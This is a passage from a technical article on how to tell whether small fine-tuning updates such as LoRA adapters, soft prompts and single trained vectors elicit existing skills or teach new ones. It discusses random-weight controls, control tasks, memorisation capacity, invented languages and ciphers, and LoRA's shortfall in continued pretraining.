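1. Build a network with the same architecture and size as the pretrained one, and fill it with random weights.
2. Train exactly the same parts on the same data, and freeze everything else.
3. Search for the best learning rate again, and train until the loss stops falling.
4. Repeat with several seeds, so that each run starts from different random weights.
5. For comparison, train every parameter of the random network on the same data.

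Training all of the random network's weights shows whether the data are enough to learn the task from scratch. If this succeeds and restricted training fails, the adapter was too limited for this network to learn the task, which supports the claim that the update could not have contained the skill. If both fail, there may have been too little data, so the result doesn't show whether the adapter was too small.

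Random networks may also need more training. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) found in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* that frozen random transformers took more steps to converge than frozen pretrained ones. Each seed's result is worth reporting separately, because a single success shows that the task can be learned without pretraining. Choosing the best of ten seeds adds only about 3.3 bits of information.

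The scale of the random weights can decide the outcome. If the weights are so small that two attention scores differ by only 0.1, the tokens get about 52% and 48% of the attention, and the layer does little more than average its inputs. If the scores differ by 20, one token gets nearly all the attention, and small changes to the adapter have so little effect that training has almost no gradient to follow. Hsu and Lai had this problem with a small attention network whose weights had a standard deviation of 1. Training failed to find a useful soft prompt, although they could calculate one that worked. A failed control may therefore mean only that training could not find the solution.

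The architecture's usual starting scale is a sensible first choice for the random weights. For most of GPT-2's matrices, that is a standard deviation of 0.02. Engineers chose such scales for networks whose weights would all be trained, so the experimenter should also try random weights with the same standard deviation as each pretrained matrix, or shuffle the pretrained weights within each matrix. Training a few scale factors in both the pretrained and untrained networks can also help. In Tan, Du and Feng's memorisation experiments, adding one trainable number to scale the output scores more than quadrupled how much an adapter could store in an untrained network.

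The experimenter must also decide whether to keep the pretrained embeddings. They contain a lot of information about which words are similar, so a network that keeps them is only partly untrained. Randomising everything tests whether pretraining mattered at all. Randomising only the layers between the embeddings and the output layer tests whether pretraining those layers mattered. If the experimenter trains the embeddings in the control, they must also train them in the pretrained network, or the two updates will differ in size.

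### Random networks that learn to add

A random network can do surprisingly well. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and feedforward layers of small transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which represent tokens and their positions, and the output layer. The networks had two layers and learned four tasks:

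- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number.
- **Recall:** read a list of labels and values, such as "a 1 b 2 c 3", and give the value for one of the labels.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers written with their digits in reverse order.
- **Bracket matching:** judge whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy in percent over ten seeds. Width is the number of entries in each token's vector.

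| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Recall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Bracket matching | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

For decimal addition, the wide network had no pretraining and 104,448 trained parameters, about 0.4% of the total. It had not memorised the sums, since training used 10 million examples and there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers. Someone who saw the same match in a pretrained model would calculate the gap recovered as 100% and might conclude that the model could already add.

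On modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles, as embeddings in fully trained networks do. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, like moving the hand of a clock. The frozen layers provided operations that could combine the angles.

Zhong and Andreas instead argue that the random network could already perform these tasks and only needed a suitable way of encoding the inputs and outputs. By that definition, ten-digit addition is latent in an untrained network. The definition is consistent, but researchers usually want to link a skill to pretraining, and finding the skill in a pretrained model doesn't establish that link if a random network already has it too.

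The results at width 16 show why the control must be as large as the model being tested. A fully trained network of that width could do modular addition, but a random one scored only 1.3%, little better than guessing. A wider random network contains many more computations that training can use, and its embeddings have more trained parameters. A small random network may therefore fail where a full-size one would succeed.

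Results also depend on which parameters are trained. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy was 0.4% on new modular sums, 17.7% on recall and 27.3% on decimal addition. It reached 92.3% on bracket matching, but that task requires little of the network, since a transformer whose attention had been replaced by a simple running sum scored 97.3%. If training only a pretrained model's output layer succeeded on tasks like the other three, that success would therefore be harder to attribute to the architecture than success from training its embeddings.

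Random networks also have limits that depend on the task. When networks had to memorise 262,144 arbitrary number combinations, fully trained networks of width 128 got 81% right and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter. Random networks with trained embeddings and output layers got 4.5% right and stored 0.41 bits. Adapters in untrained networks can store more than this, since Tan, Du and Feng's LoRA adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter in one.

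Zhong and Andreas then tested language modeling on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained network with 0.7 million parameters. The best fully trained transformers reached 1.35. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but often made no sense ("Max didn't want to get away. Max just wanted to make it so badly!"). Using four random layers instead of two made the loss slightly worse.

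A random transformer may succeed when only its embeddings are trained because this training confines its signals to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. On modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the random network's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained one. To test the explanation, researchers trained random transformers to imitate other, narrower random transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 16 to 32. The untrained control is therefore likely to fail on tasks that require tracking many things at once, even if the skill isn't particularly hard to learn with full training.

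### Choosing among random features

An update can also make a random network useful by switching parts of it off. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all the weights of image-recognition networks at their random values and trained only the batch normalisation layers, which bring each feature to a standard scale, multiply it by one trained number and add another. The networks performed surprisingly well, partly because training had disabled about a third of the random features. With 1,000 features, specifying which third to disable takes about 900 bits.

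This result affects how to interpret Sinii and colleagues' working assumption that an added vector can only amplify features already in the network. Even if the assumption is correct, pretraining may not have created those features, because a large random network also contains some that are useful by chance. Zhong and Andreas cite two other studies, from 2019 and 2020, in which researchers deleted weights from untrained networks and left the remaining weights unchanged. The resulting networks were about as accurate as trained ones.

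In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić prove that adding one fixed pattern to every input can have a similar effect. They study a network with a single layer of random units:

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

Each unit j responds when the input x points in roughly the same direction as its weights wⱼ, and then pushes the output up or down depending on the sign of aⱼ. Suppose the input is either +1 or −1, and the output should have the same sign. There are four kinds of unit:

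| Responds to | Pushes the output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Up | Helpful |
| −1 | Down | Helpful |
| +1 | Down | Unhelpful |
| −1 | Up | Unhelpful |

If the network has one of each with equal strength, they cancel and the output is always zero. Silencing the two unhelpful units makes the network give the right answer.

A pattern p can do this because adding it to the input changes what unit j receives from wⱼ · x to wⱼ · x + wⱼ · p. The added term is the same for every input, so it acts as a bias. If the network has no more units than the input has entries, any set of biases can be produced by choosing a suitable pattern. Englert and Lazić choose zero for the helpful units and a negative number for the unhelpful ones. For large enough inputs, and under some limits on the task's difficulty, the expected accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

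The theorem covers only a simple task, in which each example is a noisy copy of one of two opposite patterns. But Englert and Lazić also tested six realistic image networks on handwritten digits. Elsayed and colleagues had mostly failed to get untrained classifiers to do this task, and suspected that badly scaled weights were the cause. With suitably initialised batch normalisation layers, all six random networks came close to the accuracy that Elsayed and colleagues reported for trained ones. The best results came from stretching each digit to the full size of the learned pattern and blending the two, so better weight scaling may not explain the whole improvement.

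Englert and Lazić also prove that training can make a network harder to reprogram. On certain easily separated datasets, continued training drives every unit towards zero or one of two directions. The units then vary so little that, for some new tasks, no pattern does better than guessing. A random network is therefore not always a worse starting point than a trained one. Nor does a trained network's failure show that its architecture couldn't support the task.

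### A prompt that stores the training set

Hsu and Lai show how a soft prompt alone can make an untrained network perform a task. They use a single attention layer with random weights and, for any smooth enough function, calculate a prompt that makes the layer approximate it.

The construction copies an old statistical method called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the method predicts the output for a new input x by averaging the known outputs, with more weight on nearby examples:

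prediction(x) = Σᵢ kᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, where kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The constant h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average using exponentials, so one prompt vector can represent one example. If the input has d entries, each prompt vector has to satisfy d + 2 linear equations. Of these, d make the attention score depend on the example's position, one adjusts its overall level, and one sets the value to yᵢ. In a random network whose vectors have at least d + 2 entries, these equations almost surely have a solution.

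A prompt of n vectors is therefore a copy of n training examples, encoded for this particular random network. The frozen network only compares the new input with the stored inputs and averages their outputs, which any attention layer is built to do. The prompt clearly teaches the task, although no weight in the network changes.

The drawback is the length of the prompt. For functions with a bounded slope, the guaranteed mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2+m)), where m is the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. The table shows how much longer the prompt must be to halve this error.

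| Ways in which inputs vary (m) | Increase in prompt length |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times |
| 10 | 64 times |
| 100 | about 2 quadrillion times |

The prompt vectors also have to be larger when there are more of them. In a fully random network, the required size first falls and then rises as the network gets wider.

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a function on the surface of a sphere, where m is 2. The calculated prompts had almost the same accuracy as the statistical method they imitate. When only the attention weights were random, trained prompts were slightly more accurate, so the construction doesn't use the shortest possible prompt.

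This result weakens arguments based on the frozen weights more than arguments that the prompt is too short to carry a skill. Text varies so much that a lookup table for school mathematics would need an impossible number of vectors, and 20 vectors could store only about 20 examples this way. Deeper networks may allow shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### When the random network fails

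The contrast between random and pretrained weights is much larger in language models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their adaptation methods to randomly initialised and pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B. The table gives the best score any of their methods reached.

| Test | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.1% | 67.6% |
| IFEval (obeying instructions) | 26.6% | 68.5% |

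Even when the untrained network fails the test, its score is a useful baseline for the pretrained model. Some of IFEval's rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy by accident, so part of the pretrained model's score requires no understanding. On GSM8K, the network with random weights scores close to zero, so there is almost nothing to subtract from the pretrained model's score.

The random network's failure is good evidence that pretraining was necessary for solving the mathematics problems with these methods and data, but weaker evidence that the adapters were too small to teach mathematics. The random network also failed when the whole model was trained, so the failure was not specific to small updates. The training set had 395,000 examples, while Olmo3-7B's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens. For LoRA, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001,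 and they describe no separate search for the random networks. Better settings might raise the 1.1% somewhat, though probably not close to 67.6%.

Even a well-run control can't show what pretraining supplied. A pretrained model that could read English but not do arithmetic would have a large advantage over the random network, which would have to learn both. Experiments by Lu and colleagues show that pretraining can help a great deal without supplying anything specific to the task.

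The researchers took transformers with 12 layers, froze the attention and feedforward parts, and trained the input and output layers, the position embeddings and the normalisation parameters. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained about 107,000 parameters, or 0.086% of the network. They compared random weights with three kinds of pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the bit-memory task, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then has to restore one of them with half its bits hidden. ListOps consists of nested operations on lists of digits, and the protein task is to predict how a protein folds.

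| Frozen network | Bit memory | ListOps | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| Pretrained on text | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Pretrained on bit memory | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| Pretrained on photographs | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 7.5 |

Pretraining GPT-2 on text raised the digit score by 6.3 points, and pretraining on random bit strings (the bit-memory row) raised it by 6.1. A network can't have learned anything about handwriting from random bits, so it must have gained something more general, perhaps better ways of moving information between positions. GPT-2's improvement therefore need not come from knowledge in its training text.

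The random network's scores also need a suitable baseline. On MNIST, it achieved 93% of the text-pretrained network's improvement over the 10% expected from guessing. But a linear classifier on the raw pixels scores about 92%, so the random network may have contributed nothing. In the memory task, a network that copied the visible bits and guessed the rest would score 75%, almost exactly the random network's score. A control should therefore include a version with the frozen network removed, as in the time-series experiments.

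Much of the random transformer's ability came from its design. A frozen random LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, scored 34.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on ListOps. Hsu and Lai cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which language models with frozen random attention performed competitively.

Lu and colleagues conclude that pretraining on text produces computations that work for many kinds of data. The table supports some general benefit from pretraining, but it was small on several tasks, and pretraining on bit strings or photographs gave worse protein predictions than random weights did. Their comparison with full training was also uneven, because on CIFAR-10 the frozen network had 36 layers and the fully trained one had three.

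A better control for a specific skill would use a network pretrained on similar data without that skill. For school mathematics, an experimenter could pretrain a model on English text with the mathematics removed, then train the same adapter on it. If the adapter failed there and succeeded on the ordinary model, the difference would have to come from the mathematical text. Using saved versions from different points in pretraining would take less compute, but they also differ in general ability. Even with the filtered model, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the ordinary one had the whole skill or only most of its parts.

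### Facts that a prompt can guess

Testing for facts might seem to avoid this problem, since no general ability can reveal where a particular person was born. Researchers test for facts by asking a model to complete a sentence like "Marie Curie was born in ___". At first, they treated the share of correct answers as a lower bound on the share of facts the model had stored, because a clumsy prompt might miss some. Later researchers tried to tighten the bound by training better prompts on a separate set of facts.

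Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained prompt vectors directly and found that this let models predict another 6.4% of the facts in LAMA, the standard benchmark. They then designed control experiments to test whether the prompts were learning from the training facts rather than helping to retrieve facts already stored in the model. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this field, reports that trained prompts can retrieve some facts even from randomly initialised models.

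A random model has no facts to recall, so its correct answers must come from patterns learned while training the prompt. If 20% of the people in a test were born in London, a prompt that always produced "London" would score 20%. The lower bound then fails, because some correct answers require no stored facts. *Give Me the Facts!* also suggests that some trained prompts work better because their wording is closer to the pretraining text, which would count as elicitation.

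The experimenter can compare the pretrained and random models fact by fact and discount the facts that both get right. Some guesses will remain, because a pretrained model may correctly guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome without having read about that person, and a random model can't make that guess. *Give Me the Facts!* therefore recommends considering both the pretraining text and how common each answer is in the test. If the person never appears in the pretraining text, a correct birthplace is a guess, even though the random model got it wrong.

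## Small adapters that learn something new

The random-weights control uses the same task with a model that has not been pretrained. The other main control is to fine-tune the pretrained model on random answers or an invented rule, which it cannot have learned during pretraining.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed this kind of control for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal signals to find out what information those signals contain. If a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training data. Restricted fine-tuning has the same ambiguity.

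Their control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a preposition, whatever the sentence. The network cannot have encoded these assignments, so the probe has to memorise them. The test uses new sentences, most of whose words also appeared in training. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

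The table gives accuracy in percent for probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes performed about equally well on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12.2 points on the random tags, so the larger probe had a lot of spare capacity for memorising. Even the most selective probe got 64% of the random tags right.

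### Applying the control to adapters

As a control for an adapter, the experimenter trains another one on different answers, keeping the model, matrices, rank, number of examples and training method the same, and searches again for the best learning rate. The type of answer determines what the control can show.

| Control | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| A random answer for each example | A coin flip decides whether each pair of sentences counts as a paraphrase | The adapter can memorise the training set |
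| A random answer for each word | "Dog" is always a verb | The adapter can learn an arbitrary table and use it in new sentences |
| An invented rule | A made-up grammar | The adapter can learn a new skill, if the test uses new examples |

The control should also allow the same shortcuts as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all the states at each position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which position alone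 can't explain.

This control and the one that uses random weights can rank probes differently. In *Probing via Prompting*, prefix-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 reached 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity. But prefix-tuning barely worked on an untrained GPT-2, and by that measure it looked like the best. The paper questions the assumption that a probe must learn a random task without help from the network. GPT-2 had never seen the random tags, but it could still help the probe learn them by making each word easy to recognise.

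For adapters, the two results are compatible. The low score on the untrained network shows that pretraining helped, and the high score on random tags shows that a prefix and a pretrained network can learn something new together. Step 2 of the inference, that the update could not have carried the skill, is justified only if the score on the random-tag control is low.

### Random answers and made-up facts

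In Tan and colleagues' memorisation experiments, a rank-one adapter with 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the information in 800 random sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200.

Higher ranks matter more as the amount to be learned grows. *User as Engram* (2026) tested adapters on facts about individual users and found that every rank from 8 upwards recalled all of 100 facts, but at 1,000 facts even rank 64 got only 38% right on its first guess. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that lower-rank adapters began to fail with less to learn. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a rank-4 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter Llama memorised virtually no medical records, while a rank-1,024 adapter memorised almost half of those that appeared repeatedly in the training data. The researchers lowered the learning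 rate as the rank rose, so rank was not the only difference.

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that an adapter can't memorise every possible labelling of a dataset with far more examples than the adapter has independent parameters. A rank-r change to a matrix with d rows and k columns has r(d + k − r) independent parameters, so a rank-one change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,191. LoRA trains slightly more than this, because doubling one of its two matrices and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. The paper recommends treating the bound as a rough guide.

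If an adapter learns the real task but fails on random answers, that does not show that the skill was latent. Li and colleagues' untrained network had no latent ability to read digits, yet with 750 trained coordinates it could learn the real labels but not shuffled ones.

Whether a small adapter learns something new can also depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted made-up secrets, such as a user's two-digit code, in a training set and trained the same rank-4 adapter with SFT and with RL. With SFT, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. It stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training set, but 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. With RL, the adapter stored none of the secrets, although it scored 100% on ordinary questions whose answers were in the prompt.

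RL failed because the model rarely or never earned a reward for a secret. It never guessed an eight-digit number correctly. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts were right. An RL-trained adapter would therefore fail a control made of long random answers even if it had ample capacity to store them. A fairer control for RL uses an invented rule whose answers the model sometimes gets right by chance.

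### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, stored new text in a much smaller update. For each text, they placed one vector before it and trained the vector until a frozen model predicted the text's tokens correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, about 0.00005% of the model's parameter count.

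They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly when given the real preceding ones. They also measured the information gain, which is the fall in the number of bits needed to encode the text:

information gain = bits without the vector − bits with the vector

| Text | Longest stored text | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
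| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The fan fiction was too recent for the model to have seen, but it took up no more space than the books. The longest random text was half as long because the model couldn't predict any of it from grammar or meaning, so the vector had to supply more information per token. The information gain was about the same for all three. A vector is therefore limited by how surprising the text is, rather than by its length.

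Kuratov and colleagues made the random texts by drawing words from a list of 100,000. Models split some words into several tokens, and the later tokens are easier to guess, which the researchers note may slightly overstate capacity. The information gain may also include some bits that only tell the model to expect random words. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B initially needed 1,068 bits to encode random sequences that contained only 704 bits.

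Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that 99% accuracy can overstate how much of a text the model can reproduce. The errors clustered in the first two tokens, and when the model had to continue from its own output, one early mistake could ruin the rest. At 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96% of tokens correctly when given the real preceding ones but reproduced only 40% on its own. The researchers then lengthened each text one token at a time, adding the next token only after the vector reproduced all the previous ones. With this method, one vector stored an average of 1,438 tokens without errors.

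Recovering the text depends heavily on the frozen network. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained it, a vector could store 97 tokens, compared with 400 when they kept the first four layers. Pretraining seems to matter too. Kuratov and colleagues stored 316 tokens of random words with Llama-3.2-1B but only 139 with the older Pythia-1.4B, although both use vectors of the same length. A pretrained network can thus make it easier to store text that was not in its training data.

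Storing a text in a vector is different from learning a skill. Placing the vector before the passage it encoded cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 61.9% to 40.8%. In a test where the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. The experiments show that a tiny update can hold new content, but not that it can teach a general rule.

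### Invented languages and ciphers

Invented languages are a more demanding test, because translating new sentences takes more than recalling old ones. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rank-16 LoRA on Qwen3.5-9B for each of eight such languages. The table gives chrF++ scores on held-out sentences for six of them. These scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in characters and words.

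| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quenya | 8.6 | 68.3 | 19.6 | 74.2 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

Quenya, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Klingon, from *Star Trek*, have vocabularies that don't come from natural languages. Qwen could barely write either before training. Its scores on both stayed low for about the first 16,000 training tokens, then climbed steeply. Its scores on Esperanto and Interlingua, which borrow heavily from European languages, started high and rose steadily. The late climb for Quenya and Klingon fits teaching better than elicitation, since a model that already knew these languages should have needed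 only a few examples to start using them.

These languages are not completely new to the model, because text about all of them exists online. Some held-out sentences may also closely resemble training sentences, even though the researchers removed exact duplicates. The adapters were also not very small. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, which would be roughly 40 for each of the million or so training tokens.

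A cipher with a newly drawn key avoids the problem of earlier exposure. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) created new languages by enciphering French and Latin text. *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to decipher text in which each letter stood for another, without telling it the original language. The model's attempts were close to random. Newer models may do better, so an experimenter should check the untuned model's score on a cipher before using it as a control.

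With ciphers, an experimenter can also control how complex the rule is. There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, so a key takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. A key that rearranges the meanings of 1,000 common words takes about 8,500 bits. These figures cover only the key, because the model already knows the underlying language. By trying keys of different lengths, the experimenter can measure how much new information an adapter can learn and apply to new sentences.

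### When LoRA can turn one network into another

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how high the rank must be for LoRA to turn one network into another. Suppose a frozen, fully connected network has L layers and a target network has T layers, with D units in every layer of both. Let M be L/T, rounded down. If both networks have random weights, adapters that make the frozen network behave exactly like the target almost surely exist when

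R ≥ D / M

where R is the rank of each adapter. The biases must be trainable too, and the inputs must stay within a fixed range.

The proof uses a group of M frozen layers to reproduce each target layer. With two layers and no nonlinear operations, the frozen network multiplies its input by W₂W₁. Adding the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ alters this product by

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Each term on the right has a rank of at most R, so together they can produce a change of rank 2R. If the layers have 16 units, turning the product into an arbitrary target matrix may take a change of rank 16, which two rank-8 adapters can provide. The units output zero for negative inputs, so Zeng and Lee choose biases large enough to keep every unit positive in all but the last layer of each group. Those layers then behave as if they had no nonlinearity.

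The table applies the theorem to a target with two layers of 16 units, which has 512 weights. The counts leave out biases.

| Frozen layers | Rank needed | Trained numbers in the adapters | Weights in the frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 32 | 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

With 32 random layers, rank-one adapters are enough to build the target from scratch. The low rank is misleading because the adapters together contain twice as many numbers as the target has weights, spread over more layers.

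The theorem shows only that suitable adapters exist, but Zeng and Lee also trained some. In the four-layer case, the error was close to zero at rank 8, as predicted. At lower ranks, the trained adapters were better than the ones in the proof. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hazan and colleagues in which LoRA on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training.

The theorem implies much less about what rank-one adapters can do in large language models. Rebuilding even one arbitrary layer of 4,096 units from 32 frozen layers would take rank 128. Zeng and Lee's version for transformers, which leaves out the connections that carry signals past each layer, requires a rank of half the width to match an arbitrary target of the same size. At a width of 4,096, that is rank 2,048, and an adapter of that rank has as many trained parameters as the square matrix it changes.

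An adapter needs a lower rank when the frozen network is already close to the target. In Zeng and Lee's experiments with linear models, pretraining on related data reduced the required rank. If a pretrained model needs a much lower rank than a randomly initialized one, that is therefore some evidence that it learned part of the skill in pretraining, whereas a low rank without that comparison is not.

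### New skills from existing operations

Someone who interprets a small update as elicitation can reply that these adapters mostly recombine what the model already has. To translate Klingon, Qwen could draw on its knowledge of English and its experience with translation, so the adapter mainly had to add words and grammar. Jeong and colleagues found some support for this in the model's internal representations of the invented words, which became more similar to those of their English meanings during training.

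But nearly all learning builds on existing abilities, and if that made a skill latent, almost nothing would count as teaching. The untuned Qwen could not write Klingon. When Jeong and colleagues put relevant dictionary entries in the prompt, its translations into English from languages with invented vocabularies improved by 9.8 points on average. Training raised the scores for Quenya and Klingon by about 50 points. The adapter therefore supplied much more than access to a word list, even if it relied on the model's existing operations.

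A stronger reply is that the adapters differ greatly in size. The Klingon adapter probably had tens of millions of parameters, while the smallest updates that improve mathematics have a few dozen or fewer, so its success doesn't show that 13 parameters can teach arithmetic. The single-vector experiments narrow this gap, since the vector's gain of about 4,500 bits is close to the length of the 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72% on GSM8K. But a list of random words is much easier to specify than a method for solving word problems, so the comparison supports elicitation only if school mathematics needs more than 4,500 bits.

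Ciphers would allow a more direct comparison. The 208 bits in a 13-parameter update are enough in principle for an 88-bit key. An experimenter could train adapters of increasing size on a new cipher and on the skill in question, using the same model and training method. If the skill appeared with 13 parameters and the cipher only with 100,000, the small adapter size would be much better evidence that training had elicited the skill. The experimenter would still have to check that the tiny adapters failed on the cipher because they were too small, since training may not find the key even when an adapter could hold it.

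## New knowledge and continued pretraining

A small adapter can learn an invented language, but it can hold only a limited amount of new material. So if LoRA falls well short of full fine-tuning, training may have had to teach the model something new. The clearest shortfalls have come from continued pretraining, which trains a model further on large amounts of raw text from a new domain. However, an adapter can also fall short because it learns slowly or because the experimenter chose poor settings.

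### Code and mathematics in 2024

Early studies mostly reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, often on classification tasks that are easy for large models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested LoRA on programming and mathematics with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning (SFT on questions with answers), they made several passes over 73 million tokens of programming exercises or the 103 million tokens of MetaMath.

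They put adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every weight matrix. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The instruction-tuning scores were measured after four passes through the data.

| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
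| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

Measured from the untuned model's score of 14.5% on GSM8K, the rank-256 adapter achieved 97% of full fine-tuning's improvement in instruction tuning but only 39% in continued pretraining. In code, the adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion.

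This pattern fits the idea that instruction tuning brings out skills the model already has, while continued pretraining teaches new ones. But the continued-pretraining runs also used far more text, so the pattern could be due to the amount of text rather than the kind of learning.

When models were trained on code, LoRA damaged their other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. When the training data was mathematics, the two methods were almost equal.

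Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the change full fine-tuning made to the weights during continued pretraining on code. In one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it took more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the variance in the change. Across the model, the number needed was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank after only 250 million tokens, and it rose with more data. They suggest this may be one reason for the shortfall.

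However, they showed that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similarly high-rank change. Noise contains no skill, so the rank of a full update doesn't show how much rank the task requires. They acknowledge that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it.

Another reason for caution is that a low learning rate may have made LoRA learn code more slowly than it could have. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same rate, 0.00001, whereas in instruction tuning on mathematics LoRA's rate was 5 to 10 times as high as the rate for full fine-tuning. The published searches for the best rate cover only instruction data. A low rate is unlikely to explain LoRA's whole shortfall, because in continued pretraining on mathematics its rate was four times as high and the shortfall was larger.

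On the programming exercises, a rank-256 adapter did much better with the scaling factor α at 512 than at 256 or 32, whatever the learning rate. Thinking Machines later matched full fine-tuning at high ranks with α fixed at 32, so the best α seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

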